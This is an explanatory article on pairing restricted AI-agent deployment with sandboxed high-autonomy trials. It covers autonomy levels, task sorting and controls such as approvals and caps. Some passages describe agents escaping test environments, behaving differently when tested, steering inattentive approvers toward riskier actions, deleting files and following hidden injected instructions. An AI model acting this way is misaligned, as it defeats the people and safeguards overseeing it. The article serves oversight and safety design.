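# Restricted AI deployment paired with sandboxed trials of high-autonomy agents

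## What the design is and why it is used

In restricted deployment paired with sandboxed trials, an organisation keeps its everyday use of AI agents under tight limits and lets agents work with high autonomy only in isolated, monitored tests. Staff use a decision procedure to settle what an agent must do in a test before it gets more freedom in real work, and what would lead them to take that freedom away.

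### Agents, autonomy and reach

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal. A chatbot asked about a late parcel writes a reply, while an agent can look up the order, query the courier's system, conclude that the parcel is lost and send a replacement. The tools are ordinary software connections, such as a database query or a payment service, and the model picks each one after seeing what the last one returned. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports no consensus on the definition of an agent but lists some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps as common features.

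Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. It is separate from capability, which is how well the model does the work. Even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a choice made by an agent's developers and grades it in five levels by what the person still does. Some products already offer this choice as a setting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has permission modes that range from user approval of every tool call to fully autonomous work (*Externalization in LLM Agents*, 2026).

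Reach is a third quantity, and it is easy to confuse with the other two. It means which systems the agent can touch and what it can change there (IMDA calls this "action-space"). An agent that can only call a calculator has almost no reach, even if it runs all day with nobody watching. If an agent can edit every file in a company but stops for approval at each step, it has a lot of reach and little autonomy. The design depends on autonomy and reach being separate settings, because testers can then increase autonomy while limiting reach to systems that do not matter.

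### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In the technical sense, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach or damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs its agent tests this way. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set-up in which the model runs outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command to execute code, the testing software sends it into the sandbox, where the code runs without access to outside systems and data except where the testers have allowed it.

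A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm tests a product under an agreement with a regulator. OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* notes that no definition is universally accepted, but that such programmes generally offer temporary flexibility or waivers of rules. The agreement changes the legal terms of the test. The product may still run on live systems with real customers, and the agreement need not stop an agent from reaching the internet. Some programmes supply computing infrastructure as well as supervision.

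"It passed the sandbox" is ambiguous evidence because the sandbox could be regulatory or technical. According to Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) in *AI Sandboxes*, a regulatory sandbox produces approvals, reports and lessons for the regulator, but cannot by itself validate the technology or establish that deployment is safe. In their account, a technical sandbox produces logs of behaviour under stated conditions and supports no claims about other conditions. An assessor should therefore first ask which kind the firm means.

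### Two arrangements and a decision between them

The first arrangement is restricted deployment, in which an agent does real work but its permissions, number of steps or reach are tightly limited. Many companies already have some version of it. Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. In that survey, 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore uses. The technology companies Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey, which is more than a year old, so practice may have changed.

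The second is the high-autonomy trial, in which an agent works for long stretches inside a sandbox without anyone approving individual steps. Testers watch and record the run, and stop it if they need to.

The decision to promote or demote an agent connects the sandboxed trials with the restricted deployment. Promotion gives the agent more autonomy or reach in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the general principle that criteria for releasing, updating and retracting an agent should match its autonomy, the sensitivity of the setting and the range of things it can do.

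The nearest official statement of the whole design comes from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, test behaviour in sandboxes before production, keep high-risk agents in separate domains, and widen or roll back autonomy based on continuous evaluation. The agencies list these recommendations under different headings, among many other good practices, and do not present them as one scheme.

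### A refund agent in both arrangements

Take an online shop that wants an agent to handle refund requests. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

In everyday use, the agent reads the customer's message and the one order it concerns, then drafts a refund decision. It cannot move money. An employee reads the draft and issues or declines the refund.

Meanwhile, a copy of the agent handles 2,000 made-up requests in a sandbox without human approval. A fake payment service returns realistic replies but pays no one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends this step before an agent gets real tools because testers can count risky actions, such as money transfers, and trace the intermediate step that led to each one without real consequences. It also recommends two sandboxes, one to test which unsafe actions the agent attempts unprompted and one to test whether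 an attacker can get it to bypass its rules. The shop therefore runs one batch of requests from ordinary, awkward customers and another in which some messages contain hidden instructions to approve everything on the account.

The shop should also put the agents connected to the refund agent in the sandbox, because a test of the refund agent alone would miss attacks that come through them. In one of the cyber agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a customer support agent's badly vetted scheduling component, then uses the agent's outdated permissions to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

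Suppose that in the trial the agent follows policy on nearly all refunds under £40, but pays several larger ones twice after the payment service times out. In everyday use, the employee would have seen a second request for the same order and declined it, and the fault might never have been recorded. Once the developers have fixed the repeat payments and rerun the trial, the shop could then justify letting the agent pay refunds under £40 without approval. Larger refunds still go to an employee. If audits later turn up more errors than the trial did, the shop restricts the agent to drafting.

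### The reasoning behind the pairing

IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. More autonomy makes failure more likely, while irreversible actions and access to sensitive data make its consequences worse. Restricted deployment addresses both, because the reviewer catches some errors and narrow permissions limit the damage from the rest.

Restricted deployment leaves developers not knowing what the agent would do with more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months before. The outside evaluator METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that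 period, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns against comparing the numbers directly, because METR's figure measures the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long the model ran. But it concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The timings cover one company's product, mostly in software work, and the absolute numbers are surely out of date.

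The logs of a restricted deployment contain few long unsupervised runs, so they will rarely include a failure that needs a long run to develop. They also measure the agent together with its reviewer rather than the agent alone.

People do learn from supervised use, so this can be overstated. In the same data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, which suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But their experience covers only the tasks they happened to assign, and their growing trust is weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

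High-autonomy trials provide evidence of failures that the logs from restricted deployment lack. In simulated experiments, Anthropic researchers found failures that they describe as early warning signs, for developers to study and mitigate before agents get more authority. None of these failures was a real-world incident, and the trials are meant to find such problems before they occur in deployment.

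Uncontained trials also carry more risk than ordinary use. Agent tests run code written by the agent itself. According to UK AISI, testers also find it hard to predict which tools an agent will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it. Some tests deliberately give the agent a dangerous task.

Testers isolate high-autonomy agents in a sandbox to limit the damage from errors. Errors remain likely there, and testers want them to be, because the trials are meant to find them. The damage should be no worse than having to wipe the environment and start again. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue for deliberate stress-testing because failures in simulated or small-scale settings are recoverable and developers can use each one to strengthen the system.

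### The two assumptions

The argument works only if the sandbox stays isolated and its results carry over to real use. Singh and colleagues call these conditions containment and transfer, and list them among six assumptions needed to support any claim about deployment from a sandbox result. They add a weakest-link rule, under which a claim is no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For example, if an agent has never been tested on a time-out, two thousand correct refunds do not make up for that gap.

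Engineers have long isolated programs in sandboxes and are good at it, but they developed their methods for ordinary programs. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the possibility that capable agents will make such sandboxes ineffective, and leaves open how to test a sandbox's strength without risking a break-out. UK AISI already evaluates whether agents can escape, and holds that a more capable model needs a more secure sandbox, which means an existing sandbox may not be adequate for a newer model.

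Sandbox results may not carry over to deployment because the sandbox differs from the world. In a Singapore testing pilot that the OECD describes, a chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote in Mandarin, so a trial in English alone would have missed the problem. The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested, a possibility the six cyber agencies mention more than once.

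Jin and Lee give the first of these problems a mathematical form. Let π* be the best way of acting in the real environment, and π† the way that looks best in the operators' mistaken picture of it. If V is the value each one achieves in reality, the loss from the mistake is

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†).

On their account, Δ is zero in a one-step task, but in any setting with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture of the world that makes Δ large. This proves that large gaps are possible, but not how often they occur. Their stronger claim, that catastrophic surprises are inevitable, also depends on the premise that people keep misjudging some rare events. That premise is plausible, and it applies to sandboxes as much as to agents, because people build trials from their own picture of the world and leave out events they think are impossible.

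Measures that support one of the two assumptions can weaken the other. Live internet access and real services make a trial more like real use, but they also open routes out of it. An imitation payment service cannot lose money, but it cannot reproduce a quirk of the real one that nobody has noticed. A failure of isolation harms outsiders during the trial, whereas a failure of carry-over causes harm after promotion, when staff have already loosened the limits because the trial went well.

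### Three alternatives

An organisation could instead run every agent at moderate autonomy, with a person approving the important steps. This is simpler than the paired design, and all the evidence it produces comes from real work. But it depends heavily on the reviewers. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale and warns of alert fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some decisions come too fast for a person to check and that reviewers tend to trust AI systems more than they should.

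A company could instead restrict agents and hold no trials, which removes the danger of a break-out altogether. Some people favour this on principle. The essay Keep The Future Human, for example, argues that controllable "Tool AI" can deliver almost everything people want, without general systems that rival humans. But agents under very tight constraints lose effectiveness, according to a report summarised by MIT Sloan. A company may also want to loosen its restrictions later. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, bars its IT agent from production deployments and security changes, which make up about a tenth of its tickets, and plans to reconsider as safeguards improve. A company needs evidence to lift such a restriction, and without trials it has little of its own.

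The remaining option is to release the system to the public gradually, starting with a few users or minor tasks and expanding as results come in. This largely avoids the carry-over problem, because the evidence comes from real use, but the early users bear the losses, some of which may be permanent. People disagree about how far gradual release can replace a trial. The six cyber agencies recommend phased deployment as well as sandbox tests, while Jin and Lee put simulation first and reserve phased rollouts for cases where real-world testing is unavoidable.

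## Sorting tasks by autonomy level

Whoever runs the paired design has to decide, for each task, how much of the work a person keeps and whether the agent does it for real or only in a trial. A scale of autonomy levels helps describe the first choice. The five-level scale used here comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington. IMDA has since compressed it to four levels, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts all five.

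### The five levels

Each level is named after the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate all five with the same agent, tools and request, changing only the division of labour between user and agent. In each case, the user wants help understanding what generative AI has done to the US economy since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and makes the decisions. The agent helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms, summarising a report or completing lines of code. It may offer ideas unprompted, but it needs approval to carry them out. The user can lose control when the agent doesn't recognise that a small step involves a judgement. For example, if the agent picks the more reliable of two datasets while tidying a chart, it makes a decision that belongs to the user without the user knowing.

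At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. In the example, the user keeps the data analysis and gives the agent the reading. The agent does its share alone, though the user can see its progress and take over at any moment. The handover is the weak point because users need time to learn which jobs the agent does badly, and until then they will delegate some of the wrong ones. Taking over halfway through a task can also leave the user unsure which steps the agent finished.

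At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent now leads, planning and working for long stretches, and turns to the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it, comment and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take over. So the user's control depends on the agent asking the right question at the right time. If it asks about a weak source only after basing half a report on it, the correction may force it to redo everything that followed.

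At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off. The agent picks its own sources and datasets, and shows the user its plan without asking for comments. People who approve many requests may stop reading them, and the agent may fail to recognise that an action is consequential and so not request approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also raise the possibility that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could exploit this inattention and gradually persuade the user to approve riskier actions.

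At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles on its own, while the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Small errors can compound over many steps, and the switch doesn't help if the observer notices the problem only after the damage is done. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse, and for closed environments such as the sandboxes used in high-autonomy trials.

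In the definitions, the "user" is whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent. A level 4 agent with a software approver may run all day without a person checking anything, so an assessor should ask who the approver is.

### Why a level fits an action better than a system

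Scales like this are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best known now is for cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from level 0, no automation, through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to level 5, full automation. The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. According to PAVE's public handout *SAE Levels* (2026), the person in the driver's seat is driving up to level 2, even with their feet off the pedals, but is no longer driving from level 3 on. At level 3 that person must still respond when the car signals that it needs help, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. This makes the role close to that of an approver.

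Two of SAE's rules apply well to agents. First, a level belongs to the feature in use, not the vehicle, so the same car can be at level 1 on one road and level 3 on another. Second, a level describes the role the design gives a person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Likewise, "level 4" on a form means that somebody is supposed to approve certain actions, but it is no evidence that they read them.

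A single AI product can run at several autonomy levels, so one number may misdescribe much of what it does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 products and found that ordinary chat could be at level 1 while the same product's "deep research" mode ran at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, ran at levels 1 to 3 while an employee designed an agent and at level 5 once a change in the data triggered the agent.

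The possible losses also differ by action. The security practitioner Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. It can read every mailbox without changing anything, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. His method sets a separate autonomy level for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and an action that combines several of these gets the lowest level among them. He also gives the agent a separate identity in each workflow, because with a shared identity the most generous permission would apply to every workflow.

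This takes effort, and Zeltser concedes that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, he lowers it to one that either can enforce.

Autonomy scales number their levels differently, so a vendor's "level 4" means little unless the vendor names the scale. For example, Zeltser's level 4, where the AI acts alone and a person audits afterwards, is roughly level 5 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale.

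### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as UK AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The certificate would be a digital document stored with the agent, where other developers and agents could read it.

A developer would submit a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run its own tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

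Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could void it, such as adding a tool that can alter a database or moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then apply again, with a faster review for minor changes. Because developers often change models and prompts, many certificates would not last long.

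One proposed test is an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts a set of tasks with a person or another AI available to help. The agent gets no help in the first round and is rated level 5 if it reaches a pass mark, T. If it falls short, the helper becomes more involved each round, first approving or rejecting actions (level 4), then giving feedback (level 3), and so on until the agent reaches T. Rating an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so testers may start at the level they expect.

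This test measures how much help an agent needs, but the certificate is meant to limit how far the agent goes without help. A weak agent that never waits for approval could fail the unaided round and receive a lower level, but it would still act just as freely in deployment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out to separate autonomy from capability, and this test mixes them again. An issuer would also need to check directly that the agent stops where it is designed to stop.

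Even a sound certificate would not measure risk. They point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

### A sorting procedure

Sorting starts with a list of actions, such as reading an order, sending an email or paying a refund, each specific enough to have one answer to each sorting question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, and IMDA has a similarly long list. Five questions cover most of what a first sort needs.

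1. Can someone undo the action in time? Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which is not. For Zeltser the test is whether someone can undo the action faster than the damage spreads. A saved copy can make a deletion reversible in this sense, but he still classes the action as a deletion, because the copy may have lapsed on the day somebody needs it.
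2. How much could it cost before anyone notices? This has to include repetition, since an agent can make the same small mistake hundreds of times in an afternoon.
3. How many people would a mistake affect, and are they outside the organisation? Customers had no say in the decision to use the agent, and they may not know whom to ask for a correction.
4. Which credentials does the agent need? A key that opens one order is safer than one that opens the whole payment account. It matters more if the agent reads messages from strangers, because instructions hidden in a message can trigger anything the agent has permission to do alone.
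5. How easily can someone check the result? Osmani argues that a rewrite of a payment system, with strong tests and a clean way back, can support more autonomy than a documentation task with no authoritative text to check against.

The worst answer should set the highest autonomy level allowed in everyday use. The answers shouldn't be averaged, because an easy check afterward doesn't recover lost money. If nobody can undo the action in time and the loss would be serious, a person performs it and the agent at most drafts it, which is level 1. If the action is easy to reverse and check, level 4 or 5 is defensible. Mixed answers point to level 2 or 3, or to changing the action itself. For example, Zeltser's phishing agent can be given more autonomy once whatever it removes goes to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore it.

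An action can go into everyday use at any autonomy level up to its ceiling. If the organisation wants to exceed the ceiling, it runs the action at the higher level in the sandbox. A good trial can show that errors are rare, which may justify raising the ceiling. But it cannot make the errors smaller or reversible, so some actions should keep their current ceiling however well the trial goes.

Dayos, the automation company among IMDA's case studies, sorted its IT tickets in a similar way. It scored each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, subject only to later audits. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the cause and an engineer approves the fix. Dayos sells the product, and it reports savings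 on software licences but no error rates. The tier handled without an engineer also looks too broad. Resetting a password for the wrong person gives that person access to the account, and cancelling the reset doesn't undo what they did in the meantime. The credentials question would have revealed this risk, which Dayos's three questions can miss.

### The refund agent, action by action

On 1 December 2026, PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* reported that Amazon's customer service software includes agents like the online shop's refund agent. The invented shop might sort five actions like this.

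| Action | Level | Where it belongs | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer policy questions | 4 | Everyday use | Mistakes are cheap, and staff can check answers against the published policy |
| Draft a refund | 1 | Everyday use | Nothing happens until an employee acts |
| Issue a refund under £40 | 5 | Trial, then everyday use at level 4 if the results are good | Each loss is small, but the agent can repeat it |
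| Issue any refund | 5 | Trial only | One error can be large, and the money is hard to recover |
| Change refund rules | 1 | Everyday use, as suggestions only | One change affects every later customer |

Policy questions get level 4 because some fall outside the policy, and those go to an employee. The agent also shouldn't promise a refund on a particular order, because nobody can unsend the message and the shop may feel bound to honour the promise.

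Drafting is level 1 even though the agent writes the whole draft, since the employee makes the payment.

The second question has to include repetition because small refunds add up. If the shop gets 300 requests a day and the only safeguard is a £40 limit per refund, an agent that wrongly paid the maximum on every request would lose £12,000 in a day. The limit also wouldn't stop it from paying the same order several times, which is close to the fault seen in the earlier trial. So at level 4 the shop needs a daily limit on total refunds, say £500, and a rule that a second payment on any order goes to an employee. The payment service should enforce both. IMDA advises organisations to block forbidden actions through access controls and not to rely on instructions in a prompt.

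The task "Issue any refund" stays in the sandboxed trial because the shop wants to learn how the agent handles large sums but has no plan to let it issue real refunds of that size.

Rule changes score badly on nearly every question. They need an administrator's credentials, they affect every customer, and a subtle loosening could go unnoticed for weeks. The agent may suggest changes but has no permission to make them. Testers could still put an editable copy of the rules in the sandbox to see whether the agent rewrites them to allow a forbidden refund. The shop will want to know this before the agent handles real money.

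### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against developing agents at the highest level of autonomy. Their five levels describe how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At the next three, it chooses between paths, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this beyond predefined constraints.

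They collected claims about agents from product material, industry surveys, case studies and news, sorted the claims under fourteen values, including privacy, efficiency and safety, and asked how rising autonomy affects each value. Some benefits grow, such as how much help the agent gives, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. They think the security risk changes in kind at the highest level of autonomy. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block contact with outsiders. At the highest level, the agent writes its own code and can open a breach that nobody foresaw.

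Mitchell and colleagues cite nuclear false alarms such as the one in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people cross-checked separate warning systems and found the error. The researchers conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and they favour agents that people keep some control over.

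The argument is strongest for actions like launching a missile, which the sorting procedure would never put above level 1. It applies much less to a £15 refund. It rests on reasoned claims, without measurements of how often agents cause harm at each level. Many coding agents write and run new code, so the definition of full autonomy depends mostly on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". An agent inside a sandbox that holds is still within a constraint, so on that reading a contained trial doesn't involve full autonomy at all. Definitions also affect how products already on sale are classified. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place some deployed business agents at level 5.

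The main reply is that people learn what the risks are through contained trials. Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow such trials under their sandbox exception, and *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) recommends testing agents in safety sandboxes with deliberately malicious inputs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) records ten substantial vulnerabilities from a two-week experiment with autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues themselves want new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits, and it is hard to see how anyone could develop those methods without letting an agent test those limits somewhere safe.

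But the reply assumes that the sandbox holds, and agents that write their own code are the most likely to escape it. Finding ten vulnerabilities doesn't show how many are left. The reply also justifies only the trial, not the release of a level 5 agent afterwards. A developer who builds one for a trial still has it when the trial ends, perhaps with customers who would pay for it. Mitchell and colleagues object to development as well as deployment, and the reply doesn't answer their objection to development.

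## Restricting agents in everyday use

An autonomy level has no effect unless software or a person enforces it. In everyday use, organisations enforce it mainly through a list of permitted tools, read-only access, approval before consequential actions, caps on steps and spending, and fixed workflows. All of these slow the agent down or leave work for people, so its users have a constant reason to loosen them.

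### How tightly companies restrict their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. They report that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation.

The 68% and 74% figures are shares of those who answered each question, not of all 306 respondents. The researchers kept only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and fewer people answered each question because every question was optional. Sixty answered the question about steps, so 68% is about 41 systems. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation, so 74% is 23 systems. The ICML conference version of *Measuring Agents in Production* gives the survey's size as 86, which is still larger than the number who answered either question.

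The 74% also means less than it seems to, because respondents could tick several methods. It is the share that used human evaluation at all, and 52% ticked evaluation by another model. It includes human checks on outputs during development as well as expert approval of actions in live use.

The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts. The answers date from the second half of 2025, so today's agents may well run longer, but the reasons for the limits are probably less dated. Teams kept runs short because the problems were complex, the agent's plans varied from one run to the next, and users had to wait. Reliability was their biggest difficulty, and they mostly dealt with it by restricting the agent.

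### Permitted tools

The simplest way to limit an agent is to leave out a tool. An agent with no connection to the payment service cannot pay a refund, even if an attacker hijacks it. One company in Pan and colleagues' case studies connects its agent to a software layer that offers a few operations and hides the production system. Another gives the agent the same permissions as the employee using it. This is convenient, but a senior employee's permissions may go far beyond what the task needs.

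Several US banks have cut their internal agents' access since OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters that the banks were narrowing agents' credentials, blocking their access to passwords and records, and separating them from critical systems.

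A short list of tools also blocks legitimate work, and people then look for ways around it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without checks.) Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. In 77 reports, the shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes, provided a way around a limit. A company may stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening a password file, but a one-word shell command opens the same file. Blocking commands by name fails too, because there are so many ways to delete a file. Public reports can't give a failure rate, but these show that a list of permitted tools restricts very little if it includes an open shell.

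Users also widen the list of permitted actions themselves. One turned off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow every command and another 43% allow a general-purpose language such as Python, which is hardly safer because a Python script can do almost anything.

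### Read-only access

An agent with read-only access can inspect a system but not change it. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has an agent investigate faults in live services and write bug reports, while engineers make the repairs. JPMorgan similarly limits customers' own AI agents, which can see a balance through a connecting service but can't send money or pay a bill, according to a CNBC report cited in *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026).

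People easily accept limiting agents to read-only access. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.

Teams may be too comfortable with read-only access. Once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that, and if the agent also has internet access, it can pass on what it has read. Leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks whose effects Zhong and colleagues analysed. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, while interviewed teams said their security came largely from design choices such as read-only access. The consultancy Bain also warns in *Accelerating the AI transformation* that agents' queries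 can overload a database, slowing it for everyone else, and run up unexpected bills.

The main drawback is that a person has to carry out whatever the agent recommends, which is also why the limit tends to loosen. One agent at Axos, a US online bank, began by sorting application logs. *How Axos Bank is making agentic systems its competitive advantage*, a case study by the supplier OutSystems, reports that a second version, delivered in three days, also proposed code changes. An engineer who keeps accepting good proposals will sooner or later ask why the agent can't apply them itself.

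### Approval before consequential actions

Requiring approval lets an agent take actions that a stricter limit would forbid, while a person can still stop a mistake. But reviewing requests takes attention, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". When requests come that often, people stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

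Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, since most of the requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

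The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither point easily explains the decline within a session, which fits what users report. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

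Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to check the agents' actions more closely than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or connecting to the internet, without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone can read every line of the finished code and still miss a deleted file or a leaked password, because neither has to appear in the code.

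Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than other developers to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. This is a correlation in self-reported data, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings or training will fix approval fatigue.

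Standing rules could spare people from approving each action by letting them decide once in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

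The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Fewer prompts did not make participants more discerning, at least over one short simulated day.

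What the user sees may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user has reviewed them together, and interrupts the run only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with the usual prompts, and needed fewer interactions with the user.

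An organisation could then keep individual approval for actions that nobody can undo, which may be rare. In its February study, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls made through its API, and a model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. The model often lacked information about the customer's wider system, so the true share may be higher.

Another response to fatigue is to replace the approver with software. Anthropic's auto mode checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users weren't assigned to a mode at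 random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A company that depends on human approval should therefore lock the approval setting centrally, as the product allows. Otherwise a vendor's new default can remove the approval step without anyone at the company deciding to.

### Caps on steps and spending

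A cap stops a run once it reaches a set number of steps, length of time or amount of spending. This limits how far a mistake can compound and how much an agent can spend repeating itself. Some of the US banks now limit how long their agents can run, according to one of Reuters' sources. A cap doesn't prevent damage from a single bad step. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a command with misplaced quotation marks wiped an entire drive.

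Restricting agents can leave work unfinished. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 39% of developers reported hitting usage limits before completing a task. Vendors set many such limits for commercial reasons, but a safety cap would interrupt work in the same way. It may be better for the agent to stop and ask before it reaches the cap. Among developers who had stepped in because a run took too much time or money, 63% wanted the agent to check in when it used more of either than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

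A step cap can weaken even if nobody raises it, because a step isn't a fixed amount of work. One shell command can start a script that performs hundreds of operations, so an agent that writes longer scripts does more within the same cap.

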